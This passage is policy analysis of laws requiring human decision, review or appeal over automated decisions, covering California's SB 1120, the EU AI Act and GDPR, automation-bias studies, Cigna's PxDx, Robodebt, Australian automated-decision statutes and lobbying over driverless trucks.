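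Some laws require a person to make the decision. Others let software make it but require a person to review it, oversee it or hear appeals. The type of requirement greatly affects how many people an AI-run firm would need. Suppose a lender refuses 20,000 applicants a year (all figures here are invented). If a person must spend 30 minutes deciding each refusal, the lender needs 10,000 hours of work a year, or five to six full-time staff. If a person only has to approve the software's refusals, at two minutes each, it needs 667 hours. If a person reviews only the refusals that applicants contest, and 1% of them do, it needs 100 hours at 30 minutes each.

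### A doctor must decide: California's SB 1120

Health insurers often refuse to pay for care that they consider medically unnecessary. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, software may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether the care is necessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

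Insurers may still use software to sort requests and summarize records. The specific ban covers only denying, delaying or modifying care, so software can probably approve a request alone. This makes refusals more expensive to process than approvals, because a doctor has to review them. If a doctor's time costs $180 an hour, as assumed earlier for Doctronic, a five-minute review costs $15, and an insurer would lose money by refusing a $10 claim. An AI-run insurer that obeyed the law would have a reason to pay small claims and save its doctors' time for large ones.

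That is good for patients, but AI could still make most of the insurer's operating decisions. It could set the premiums, choose which hospitals to contract with, and draft the coverage policies that the doctors apply.

Other states are passing similar laws. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) describes legislatures moving from broad rules on AI to rules on coverage decisions. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity and to exercise independent judgement.

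### A person must be able to intervene: Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include many used to screen job applicants, assess people's credit and price health insurance. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much. A separate article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

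These rules generally don't require a person to look at every decision. An AI-run recruitment agency could let software reject 10,000 applicants while a trained employee watched a dashboard and had the power to intervene. The Act is stricter about some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

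### A person must be available on appeal: Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person put their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

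A firm might try to avoid the ban by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A low score led to a refusal in almost every case, and the applicant would have had no effective protection if only the bank's final step counted.

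The court considered how much the score influenced the result, not just whether a bank employee was involved. This reasoning is close to the rough test suggested earlier, under which an organization is AI-run if it would do the same things with every recommendation approved automatically.

A Dutch appeals court also rejected token human review in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said employees had checked the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic. A firm can therefore lose a case over token review, although the drivers had to sue and then appeal to win.

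A right of appeal also doesn't help people who don't use it, and most don't. In 2022, private insurers that run Medicare plans fully or partly denied 3.4 million requests for approval of care, according to an analysis by KFF, a health policy research organization. Patients and doctors appealed about 10% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 83% of those, or roughly 8% of all denials. People probably appeal the worst decisions first, so the insurers would not have overturned all the others on appeal, but they surely would have overturned some.

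### 100 hours of doctors' time

Doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, signed its denials but gave each one almost no attention. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes a system called PxDx that compared the test or procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When the two didn't match, the system put the claim in a batch for a Cigna doctor to reject. A former Cigna doctor said that rejecting 50 claims took about ten seconds and that the doctors did not open the patients' files.

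Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected about 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours. At $180 an hour for doctors, the longer reviews would have cost $4.5 million instead of $18,000, so the insurer had a strong financial reason to keep reviews short. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

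Cigna objected that PxDx only matched codes and was not AI, that it covered fairly cheap tests and procedures, and that it ran after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. These are fair points, though patients could still receive the bill. But the example is more worrying because the system was so simple. PxDx could only sort claims into batches, and reporters could work out from Cigna's own records how little time the doctors spent. A current AI system could write a separate, plausible explanation for every refusal, and an inspector reading the file might assume that a doctor had thought about it.

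SB 1120 would clearly prohibit a 1.2-second review of whether care is necessary, because nobody can consider a medical history that quickly. But it sets no minimum time, so a doctor who spends 40 seconds reading the software's summary of the patient's record might or might not comply, and the state would struggle to check.

### Do reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Even reviewers with plenty of time often accept wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated the likelihood of cancer in 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions and, after a practice set, made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

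| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but when the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. That group had only five people, so the figure is rough.

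Training in the use of AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of such training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored an average of 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others. If they also averaged 84.9% on the three cases with sound advice, they must have averaged only about 62% on the other three.

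Explaining an AI's output to the people overseeing it may not help them catch its errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US clinicians to work out why patients were struggling to breathe. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. A deliberately biased AI model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly help. This is a problem for Article 14, which relies on overseers being able to interpret a system's output.

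Reviewers without medical training can be just as deferential. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between equally qualified job candidates of different races. With no AI advice or neutral advice, people chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rates. When the simulated AI's recommendations strongly favoured one race, people followed them up to 90% of the time.

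Reviewers may do better at work than in these experiments, because at work they can ask a colleague or order another test, and their mistakes have consequences. But the experiments also made AI errors unusually common. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw a wrong suggestion in 30% of the test cases. If a real system is wrong once in 500 cases and a reviewer checks 50 a day, the reviewer sees one error every ten working days. It is hard to stay alert for errors that rare, and it gets harder as the AI improves. The remaining errors are also likely to be the most convincing ones.

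Even a reviewer who defers this often has a job because of the rule, and may deter the firm from the crudest errors.

### Blame without control

When a reviewed decision goes wrong, people tend to blame the reviewer. In her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, protecting the reputation of the technology and its maker.

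One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. They had had little practice at this because automation usually did it. The pilots made mistakes, and much of the public discussion focused on those. Elish also blames the system, which did most of the flying and then handed control back when flying was especially difficult.

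An insurance doctor who signs hundreds of refusals an hour is in a similar position. The employer will usually pay any damages, but the doctor's name is on the decision and the medical board can discipline only the doctor. An AI-run firm may find such a reviewer worth the salary just to have someone to blame. If the reviewer overrules the software and is wrong, the study of mock jurors who judged radiologists suggests that people will be even harsher. Reviewers therefore have good reasons to agree with the software, even when the law gives them the power to disagree.

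### What would count as a real review?

Utah's November 2026 draft law on clinical AI tries to rule out token review by describing it. For a review to be meaningful, the clinician must assess each output before the patient receives it and have the authority to change or reject it. Nonalgorithmic lists five practices that would not count:

- looking at only some of the outputs;
- reviewing an output once the patient already has it;
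- verifying merely that the software worked or that someone filled in the whole form;
- treating the clinician's silence as approval;
- leaving the clinician with too heavy a caseload, or too little time or information, for a proper judgement.

A process like Cigna's at a Utah hospital would fail at least the last test. Doctronic's later phases, in which clinicians would check renewals afterwards and then check only a sample, would fail the first two. The draft would still allow these practices, but a system that relied on them would count as directive or autonomous and need a sandbox agreement.

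The ban on letting outputs go ahead by default may be the cleverest rule on the list. When outputs take effect unless someone objects, an overloaded clinician approves them by doing nothing. Under the ban, they wait for approval, so an overloaded clinician creates a queue, and the hospital has to hire more reviewers or use the system less. The clinician can still clear the queue by clicking faster, so the ban works only together with the rule on time and caseload. That rule's phrase "too little time" is vague. A number would be easier to enforce, but ten minutes might be far too long for an acne cream and much too short for chemotherapy.

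Utah's draft would also make hospitals record, for every AI tool, which version they run, which patients it is for, who may act on its output, and when a clinician must review or overrule it. The state could enforce this through the hospital's licence. But from December 28, 2026, federal rules will no longer require makers of certified health record software to disclose how their predictive tools were built and how well they perform. Utah's draft would make hospitals obtain that information before using a tool, which may be difficult if vendors don't have to provide it.

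Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, think that legislators often fall into the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Because software lacks common sense and people have it, legislators add a person to the process and assume that the result will combine the strengths of both. It can just as easily combine their weaknesses. People behave differently when they work with a machine than when they work alone, as the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did.

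*Humans in the Loop* recommends first deciding what purpose the person should serve. Someone who is there to catch errors needs time, expertise and independent information. Someone who is there to show respect for the applicant may mainly need to listen, and someone who is there to slow the process down might not need to be an expert. Crootof and colleagues also describe a "warm body" role, which exists to keep a human in work. That role might be enough for a law meant to protect human employment, but it shouldn't be expected to improve decisions.

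The law should then regulate the whole system of people, software and organization. Crootof and her co-authors say regulators have done this with some success for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. US nuclear regulators, for example, license reactor operators, test them on simulators and examine control room layouts, and federal law limits how long train crews may work. Crootof and her co-authors cite the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act as an example of what to avoid.

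For an insurer, this approach could mean limits on doctors' caseloads and regular tests with planted errors. Airports already run similar tests on screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. A regulator could also compare how often the software is wrong with how often doctors overrule it. If an audit found that the software wrongly refused 3% of claims and the doctors reversed only 0.1%, they could be catching at most one error in 30.

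Checking whether reviewers catch planted errors would be a much better test than a signature. It would also cost more, including for human-run insurers that use AI. An insurer whose reviewers caught every planted error could still have AI run everything else.

### Should the law sometimes require automation?

Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, rejects the assumption behind most of these rules. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it odd that legislators insist most strongly on a human decision when the stakes are highest, because mistakes there do the most harm. If software makes fewer mistakes than people, requiring a human decision can hurt those the law is meant to protect. Lobel wants the law to encourage automation in such cases, sometimes require it, and in some circumstances prohibit human intervention.

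On this view, legislators judge AI by its failures and seldom ask how often people fail at the same task. Lobel proposes comparing people and AI on performance, access, explainability, how easily others can trace their errors, how quickly they improve, and how liability applies to them. Human reasoning is opaque too, and people are bad at judging their own accuracy. Laws that require a human decision may reinforce patients' distrust of AI. In experiments, this distrust leads some patients to accept worse care to have a human decide.

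Lobel's best precedent comes from aviation. In some airspace, planes may fly with just 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. Regulators decided that software holds altitude more reliably than pilots do, and passengers accept this. Lobel would extend the idea to tasks such as clearing old criminal records and detecting unequal pay.

Experiments on people working with AI give the argument some support. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better. A law that requires a human reviewer could therefore worsen the decisions of a very good system.

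It is hard to decide when software has earned this treatment. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy is good enough for a system that detects sepsis, and said nobody knows. A system can also do well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients. Some of Lobel's examples are contested too. Lobel says risk scores in criminal courts reduce racial bias overall, but researchers still disagree about how to measure the scores' fairness.

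Lobel treats lost jobs as a separate problem, which governments should address through retraining, taxation and social welfare. That is a reasonable response to people who want human reviewers only to preserve jobs, but a weaker one to the concern in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions will stop serving people they no longer need. Retrained workers who receive welfare still can't block a firm's decisions by refusing to carry them out.

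But a duty to automate would not necessarily put human-run firms out of business. Airlines comply with the altitude rule by buying autopilots, and people still run the airlines. A human-run insurer could likewise let software decide claims and keep people in charge of everything else. The firms in danger would be those that compete by offering human decisions, which the law would forbid.

### Britain turns a ban into a right of appeal

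Britain kept the GDPR's Article 22 after leaving the EU, but Parliament replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The change took effect in early 2026. A firm may now generally let software alone make a significant decision about a person if it tells them about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. The old restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

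For most commercial decisions, Britain used to require a human unless an exception applied, and now requires one only on request. In the invented example, this could cut the lender's human work from 10,000 hours a year to about 100. The saving might be smaller in practice, because many lenders could already rely on the contract exception or on consent.

The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so a token signature shouldn't be enough to avoid the safeguards. Ministers could make this test stricter or looser without a new Act, by specifying in regulations what counts as meaningful.

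### The EU delays one rule and reconsiders another

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in mid-2026 to postpone them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

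The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the Act, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards the Act as overregulation and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly give the EU more time. The duty in Article 14 remains, but an AI-run recruitment agency that opened in December 2026 would have almost a year before it applied, and the EU has already shown that it is willing to move the date.

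The EU has not yet changed Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to let firms make solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, even if a human could make them (Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*). Currently, if a loan officer could decide an application, it is hard to argue that automation is necessary for the contract, but the proposal would remove that objection.

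The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the Commission was also turning Article 22 from a ban with limited exceptions into something closer to a permission. National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, partly agreed. An early Council draft dropped the change to Article 22's structure, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A May version again included people's right not to be subject to automated decisions except under specific conditions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

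The looser reading of "necessary" lasted longer. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, restates the right in an explanatory passage and adds that a firm may still decide by software alone even if a human could also have decided. If several automated methods would work equally well, the firm should use the least intrusive. So the governments' draft kept the ban in principle but widened the exception that matters most to lenders and insurers.

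The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027. The two sides can negotiate only after that. EU leaders had asked in March for agreement on the whole package by the end of 2026.

If the June wording becomes law, an AI-run lender in the EU could refuse ordinary loan applications without human involvement and would have to involve a person only when an applicant asked. That is close to the British position. Until then, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling apply, and a lender relying on the contract exception still has to explain why it needs software to make the decision.

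## Are public agencies better protected than firms?

A tax office can't lose customers to a cheaper rival, because nobody is allowed to set up a competing tax office. A public agency could therefore stay human-run long after AI could do its work for less, as long as the government was willing to pay the extra cost.

Budgets and backlogs test that willingness. Suppose an agency has 100 officials who each work 1,800 hours a year and together handle 360,000 applications, spending half an hour on each. If applications double and the budget doesn't, the officials must either halve the time they spend on each one or let half the applicants wait. AI could cause such a surge by making applications and appeals easier to write, as it seems to have done with complaints in US federal courts.

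The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) argues that automation may be critical where agencies face high volumes of decisions, and that delays and human error can seriously harm applicants. Governments also compare themselves with one another, and finance ministers in other countries would like to match Estonia's savings. *Law and Empathy in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2023) reports that Estonia has saved an estimated 2% of its GDP each year by automating much of its bureaucracy.

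### Limits on using outsiders

The US Constitution restricts how far Congress can give government power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. A private body may assist an agency that keeps control, but the Court requires little control. In 2025 it upheld a telephone subsidy programme in which a private company estimates how much money is needed, and the estimates count as approved if the Federal Communications Commission does nothing for 14 days. Under Utah's draft law on medical AI, such silence would not count as meaningful review.

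Federal procurement rules also forbid agencies from contracting out "inherently governmental" functions. A 1998 law defines these as work so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must do it, such as using discretion to apply the government's authority. The definition normally excludes advice and recommendations. A contractor's AI could therefore draft every decision, as long as a federal employee made each final decision.

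Congress can also allow contractors to do more, and it has let them process Medicare claims since the programme began. In January 2026 Medicare started a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide in advance whether it will cover certain treatments. Only a licensed clinician may refuse coverage, much as California requires of private insurers, and Medicare checks the quality of the companies' decisions. But it also pays the companies a share of the money they save, which gives them a reason to keep the clinicians' reviews short.

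Neither of these limits clearly applies to software that an agency runs itself, because the software is not a private party or a contractor. Under a third rule, which the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), an official confirmed by the Senate must be able to review the rulings of patent judges. The official doesn't have to review any particular ruling, so an agency could probably satisfy a similar rule for AI by giving its head the power to review the AI's decisions, even if the head rarely used it.

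### Hearings and reasons

People who deal with an agency have some rights that customers of a firm usually lack. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their benefits, and that the decision-maker must be impartial and explain the decision. The Court had held in 1936 that "the one who decides must hear", though it let officials have subordinates sift the evidence.

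It is hard to check whether the official who signed a decision actually made it. In 1941 the US Supreme Court said that judges should not normally question officials about how they reached a decision. A claimant who suspects that an official copied an AI's answer may therefore be unable to question the official about it.

Coglianese thinks agencies could meet their duty to give reasons even when they use AI systems that nobody can fully explain. They would describe in general terms how a system works and show that it performs at least as well as the existing process. Courts already accept a food inspector's thermometer reading without anyone explaining how the thermometer works. The comparison is less convincing for disability benefits. An inspector can check one thermometer against another, but two doctors may disagree about whether a claimant can work. A claimant who wants to appeal also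 needs to know what to dispute.

### Does a decision need a human mind?

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million in 2014, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to waive the interest. An official entered some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, a figure that supposedly included interest. The official never read the letter. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later agreed to waive only a very small part of the interest.

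Pintarich argued that the letter had already waived the rest. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges accepted his reading of the letter but still ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The official had not considered a waiver, partly because he wrongly thought he lacked the authority to grant one, so he had made no decision. The High Court refused to hear an appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

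The ruling seems to protect human officials, since an agency may not have made a decision if its software sends a letter that no person has thought through. But here it protected the agency against a man who had relied on its letter. Justice Duncan Kerr, who dissented, thought that letting officials disown an apparent decision because they had meant something else would undermine administrative law. He also thought the expectation of a human mental process was fast becoming outdated. The majority expected such cases to be rare, which is harder to believe now that software can write every letter an agency sends.

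### Legislatures can do without the mind

Parliament can avoid the problem in Pintarich's case by passing a law that counts a computer's decision as a person's. Since 2001 an Australian statute has let the head of the social security department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which the law treats as the department head's own. By 2024 the Attorney-General's Department had found 46 instances of legislation authorizing automated decisions.

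Australian government lawyers now have a standard way to draft these provisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) advises that software needs express authority from Parliament to make a decision under legislation, and that the law must name a human, by job title, who is ultimately responsible. Oddly, the note also lists the agency itself as an option when it is a separate legal entity.

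Germany has set a clearer limit. Since January 2017, its agencies have been able to issue fully automated administrative acts if a law authorizes them and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgement. Article 22 of the GDPR allows this because it exempts decisions authorized by law. German tax offices can assess a return entirely by computer, but if the taxpayer writes an explanation in a special free-text box, an official looks at it.

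Micklitz, Pollicino and colleagues (2021) explain in *Regulation and Policy* that tax and social security suit this approach because legislators have already written many of the rules to minimize discretion. They add that removing all discretion can defeat a benefit's purpose, for example when the wording excludes someone in obvious need. The German limit therefore protects officials only where the law still calls for their judgement. A legislature that wanted to automate more could replace "the official may make an exception for hardship" with a formula.

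An Australian government bill of 2026 on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support, would have let the scheme's chief executive arrange for programs to exercise discretion, make evaluative judgements or form a "state of mind". The last phrase seems to respond to Pintarich's case. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, knew of no precedent for it in Australian law, and wanted Parliament to forbid automated discretion except where it clearly benefited the person affected.

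The government described the powers more modestly, saying they would cover some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments (Department of Health, *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026). An amendment required the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. The bill became law on August 20 (Weisenberger, *Robodebt encore*, 2026).

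The bill as a whole was mainly meant to control costs. The scheme pays out more than A$50 billion a year, and Australia's national and state leaders had agreed in January to cut its annual cost growth to 5% or 6%, or lower, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). Automation was only part of the plan, since much of the bill tightens eligibility and fights fraud. But agencies face this kind of budget pressure in place of competition.

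### Robodebt

Critics of the disability bill had reason to worry. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency pursued supposed overpayments through a scheme known as Robodebt. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The scheme's software spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

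Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits. Averaging would spread the earnings across the whole year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person would seem to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Officials had previously checked such discrepancies, often by asking employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

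In approving a settlement in 2021, Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The settlement included A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay A$475 million more. In 2023, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, concluded that removing "the human element" was a key factor in the harm (quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, 2025).

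Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and people ran the agency throughout. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the law, but senior officials went ahead anyway. A better AI system might have noticed that averaging income made no sense for people with irregular work. A caseworker who phoned an employer would have noticed too, but the scheme had removed most of those calls to save money.

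### Putting people back

Before the Royal Commission reported, many governments had already adopted the obvious remedy of requiring an official to oversee the software. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

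Green concluded that people mostly could not do what these policies expected of them. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions did overrule software, but often to jail defendants it had recommended releasing. The results were more encouraging in at least one place, a child welfare office in Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green also feared that a weak human check would make the public more willing to accept bad software, and would let vendors and agencies blame junior staff when the software failed.

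Green's evidence predates current AI, but later experiments on reviewers have mostly supported it. In a more recent Australian case, oversight failed in a different way. Job seekers there can lose their benefits if they repeatedly miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. Until 2022, the law required officials to cut or cancel payments when a person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave officials discretion, so they had to consider the person's circumstances before cancelling.

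Nobody changed the software to match. Officials still judged whether the job seeker had an excuse, but the system cancelled the payment as soon as they recorded a failure. The officials did not use the new discretion either, according to Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers' benefits*. The system unlawfully cancelled 964 people's payments before the department paused these cancellations in July 2024, and another 45 people lost theirs afterwards. In December 2025 the government announced funding for compensation and better safeguards, according to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

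Unlike the judges in Green's survey, who had discretion and often used it badly, these officials had discretion only in law, because the software had no step where they could use it. An inspector who looked only at the statute and the staff list would have concluded that people were making the decisions.

Another Australian system openly removes officials' discretion. Since 2024 an algorithm has helped decide how much support older people receive at home or in care, and human assessors must accept its result, as Brennan and her co-authors describe. The assessors keep their jobs, but their role is to supply the system with information. By March 2026 people had asked for 834 reviews, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating.

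Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. Australia is still far from that. The Royal Commission recommended considering a common legal framework for automated decisions, but Australia still had none when Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) proposed one in September. The government had asked the Attorney-General in July to develop its own framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

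### Human-run in law, AI-run in practice

An agency can remain human-run in law while AI makes most of its decisions, and under Australia's approach it would need very few people. Suppose software makes ten million decisions a year and a statute treats them all as made by one department head, who works 2,000 hours. The head would have about 0.7 seconds for each decision, even less than Cigna's doctors spent. The rule doesn't keep that person in control, but it still gives courts and legislators someone to hold responsible, much as the human-director rule does for companies.

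An agency that automates individual cases can still be human-run if people set its priorities, write its policies and decide when to make exceptions, as they do in many German tax offices. But if AI also took over those choices and the department head approved whatever it proposed, the agency would be human-run only in the legal sense.

Coglianese sees advantages in relying less on officials, because much of administrative law exists to stop them from pursuing their own interests or ignoring the legislature. Software does neither if accountable people design and audit it well. But *Gradual Disempowerment* counts officials' ability to refuse orders as a safeguard. Both arguments apply to a caseworker who ignores the rules, since they may be denying benefits out of prejudice or refusing to collect a debt that the government has no right to claim.

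Agencies are better protected than firms from competition, but their own governments can more easily exempt them from the laws that protect human-run organizations. A company that wants an exemption has to persuade legislators, whereas a government with enough votes can write one for its agencies into its own bill. A constitutional right is harder to remove. No US state can abolish the hearing that *Goldberg* requires before the state stops someone's welfare benefits, although the Supreme Court has never had to decide whether the impartial decision-maker at that hearing must be a person.

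## Who lobbies for and against these rules, and who wins?

A company that wants an exemption from a licensing law has to persuade a legislature or an agency, usually against opposition from people who earn their living from the law. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organize better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose, with invented figures, that a licensing rule costs ten million households $10 a year each and brings 20,000 licence holders $5,000 a year each, so that both sums come to $100 million. No household will spend a day lobbying over $10, but a licence holder may pay $100 a year to an association that defends the rule.

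Licence holders may still be tempted to let their colleagues pay for lobbying. Olson thought associations got around this by also offering members other benefits. One of his examples was the American Medical Association (AMA), whose members got medical journals and help with malpractice suits.

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries obtain regulation from politicians in return for votes and money, often to keep rivals out. He tested this on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to set higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, and lower limits where railways had more short-distance freight to lose.

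Bruce Yandle added in 1983 that rules last longest when moral advocates and people who profit from the rules both support them. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on principle, and bootleggers because they sold more illegal liquor when the legal shops closed. A politician could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists. Medical licensing has a similar coalition of patient advocates and doctors.

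### When the challenger is richer

These theories predict that professions will strongly defend their licences while they are rich and organized, and US doctors are both. The AMA spent more than $20 million on federal lobbying in 2024, about as much as Meta.

But Olson's argument implies that AI companies have an even greater advantage. If 20,000 licence holders pay $100 each, their association has $2 million to spend. One AI company that expects to earn $50 million a year from a change in the law could spend $5 million without needing anyone else to contribute.

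A company that these rules keep out has a reason to lobby for its own exemption instead of repeal, because repeal would also let in competitors who paid nothing for the campaign. That may be part of the appeal of sandboxes, which exempt one company at a time. Changing the law for everyone takes a campaign paid for by somebody with a wider interest, such as an investor or a trade group.

Incumbents can also change sides. A doctor who owns a large practice might earn more by replacing half the staff with software, while the doctors on the staff would lose their jobs. Their association would then struggle to represent both groups. Trucking has already split this way.

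### A person in the driver's seat

The Teamsters, a union that represents many US truck drivers, wants states to require a person in every driverless truck. California's legislature passed such a bill, AB 316, by large majorities in 2023. It would have required a trained human operator in autonomous vehicles weighing more than about five tons. (A later California law about AI and legal defences has the same number but is unrelated.)

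Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying the state's Department of Motor Vehicles already had the authority to decide when such vehicles were safe. He vetoed a very similar bill, AB 2286, in 2024 for much the same reason. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote, but it has not done so in more than 40 years.

California's drivers had some protection even without those bills, because the DMV's rules barred companies from testing heavy driverless trucks on public roads. The DMV began to allow such tests in April 2026, and Kodiak, a driverless-truck developer, received the first permit in August, according to Herger (2026), in *US Drivers' Union Sues California DMV About Autonomous Truck Regulation*. The new rules also let companies apply to use the trucks commercially, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026).

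The Teamsters sued California on August 5. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, describes the suit as a problem for the state's next governor, who will have to balance organized labour against the technology industry. Companies can keep applying for permits unless a court blocks the rules or Newsom's successor changes them.

On safety, the union argues that because a loaded truck can weigh 40 tons, a person should be there to deal with a burst tyre, a police officer or a failed sensor. The companies answer that software does not get tired, drunk or distracted, and that crashes involving large trucks driven by people kill about 5,000 people a year in the United States.

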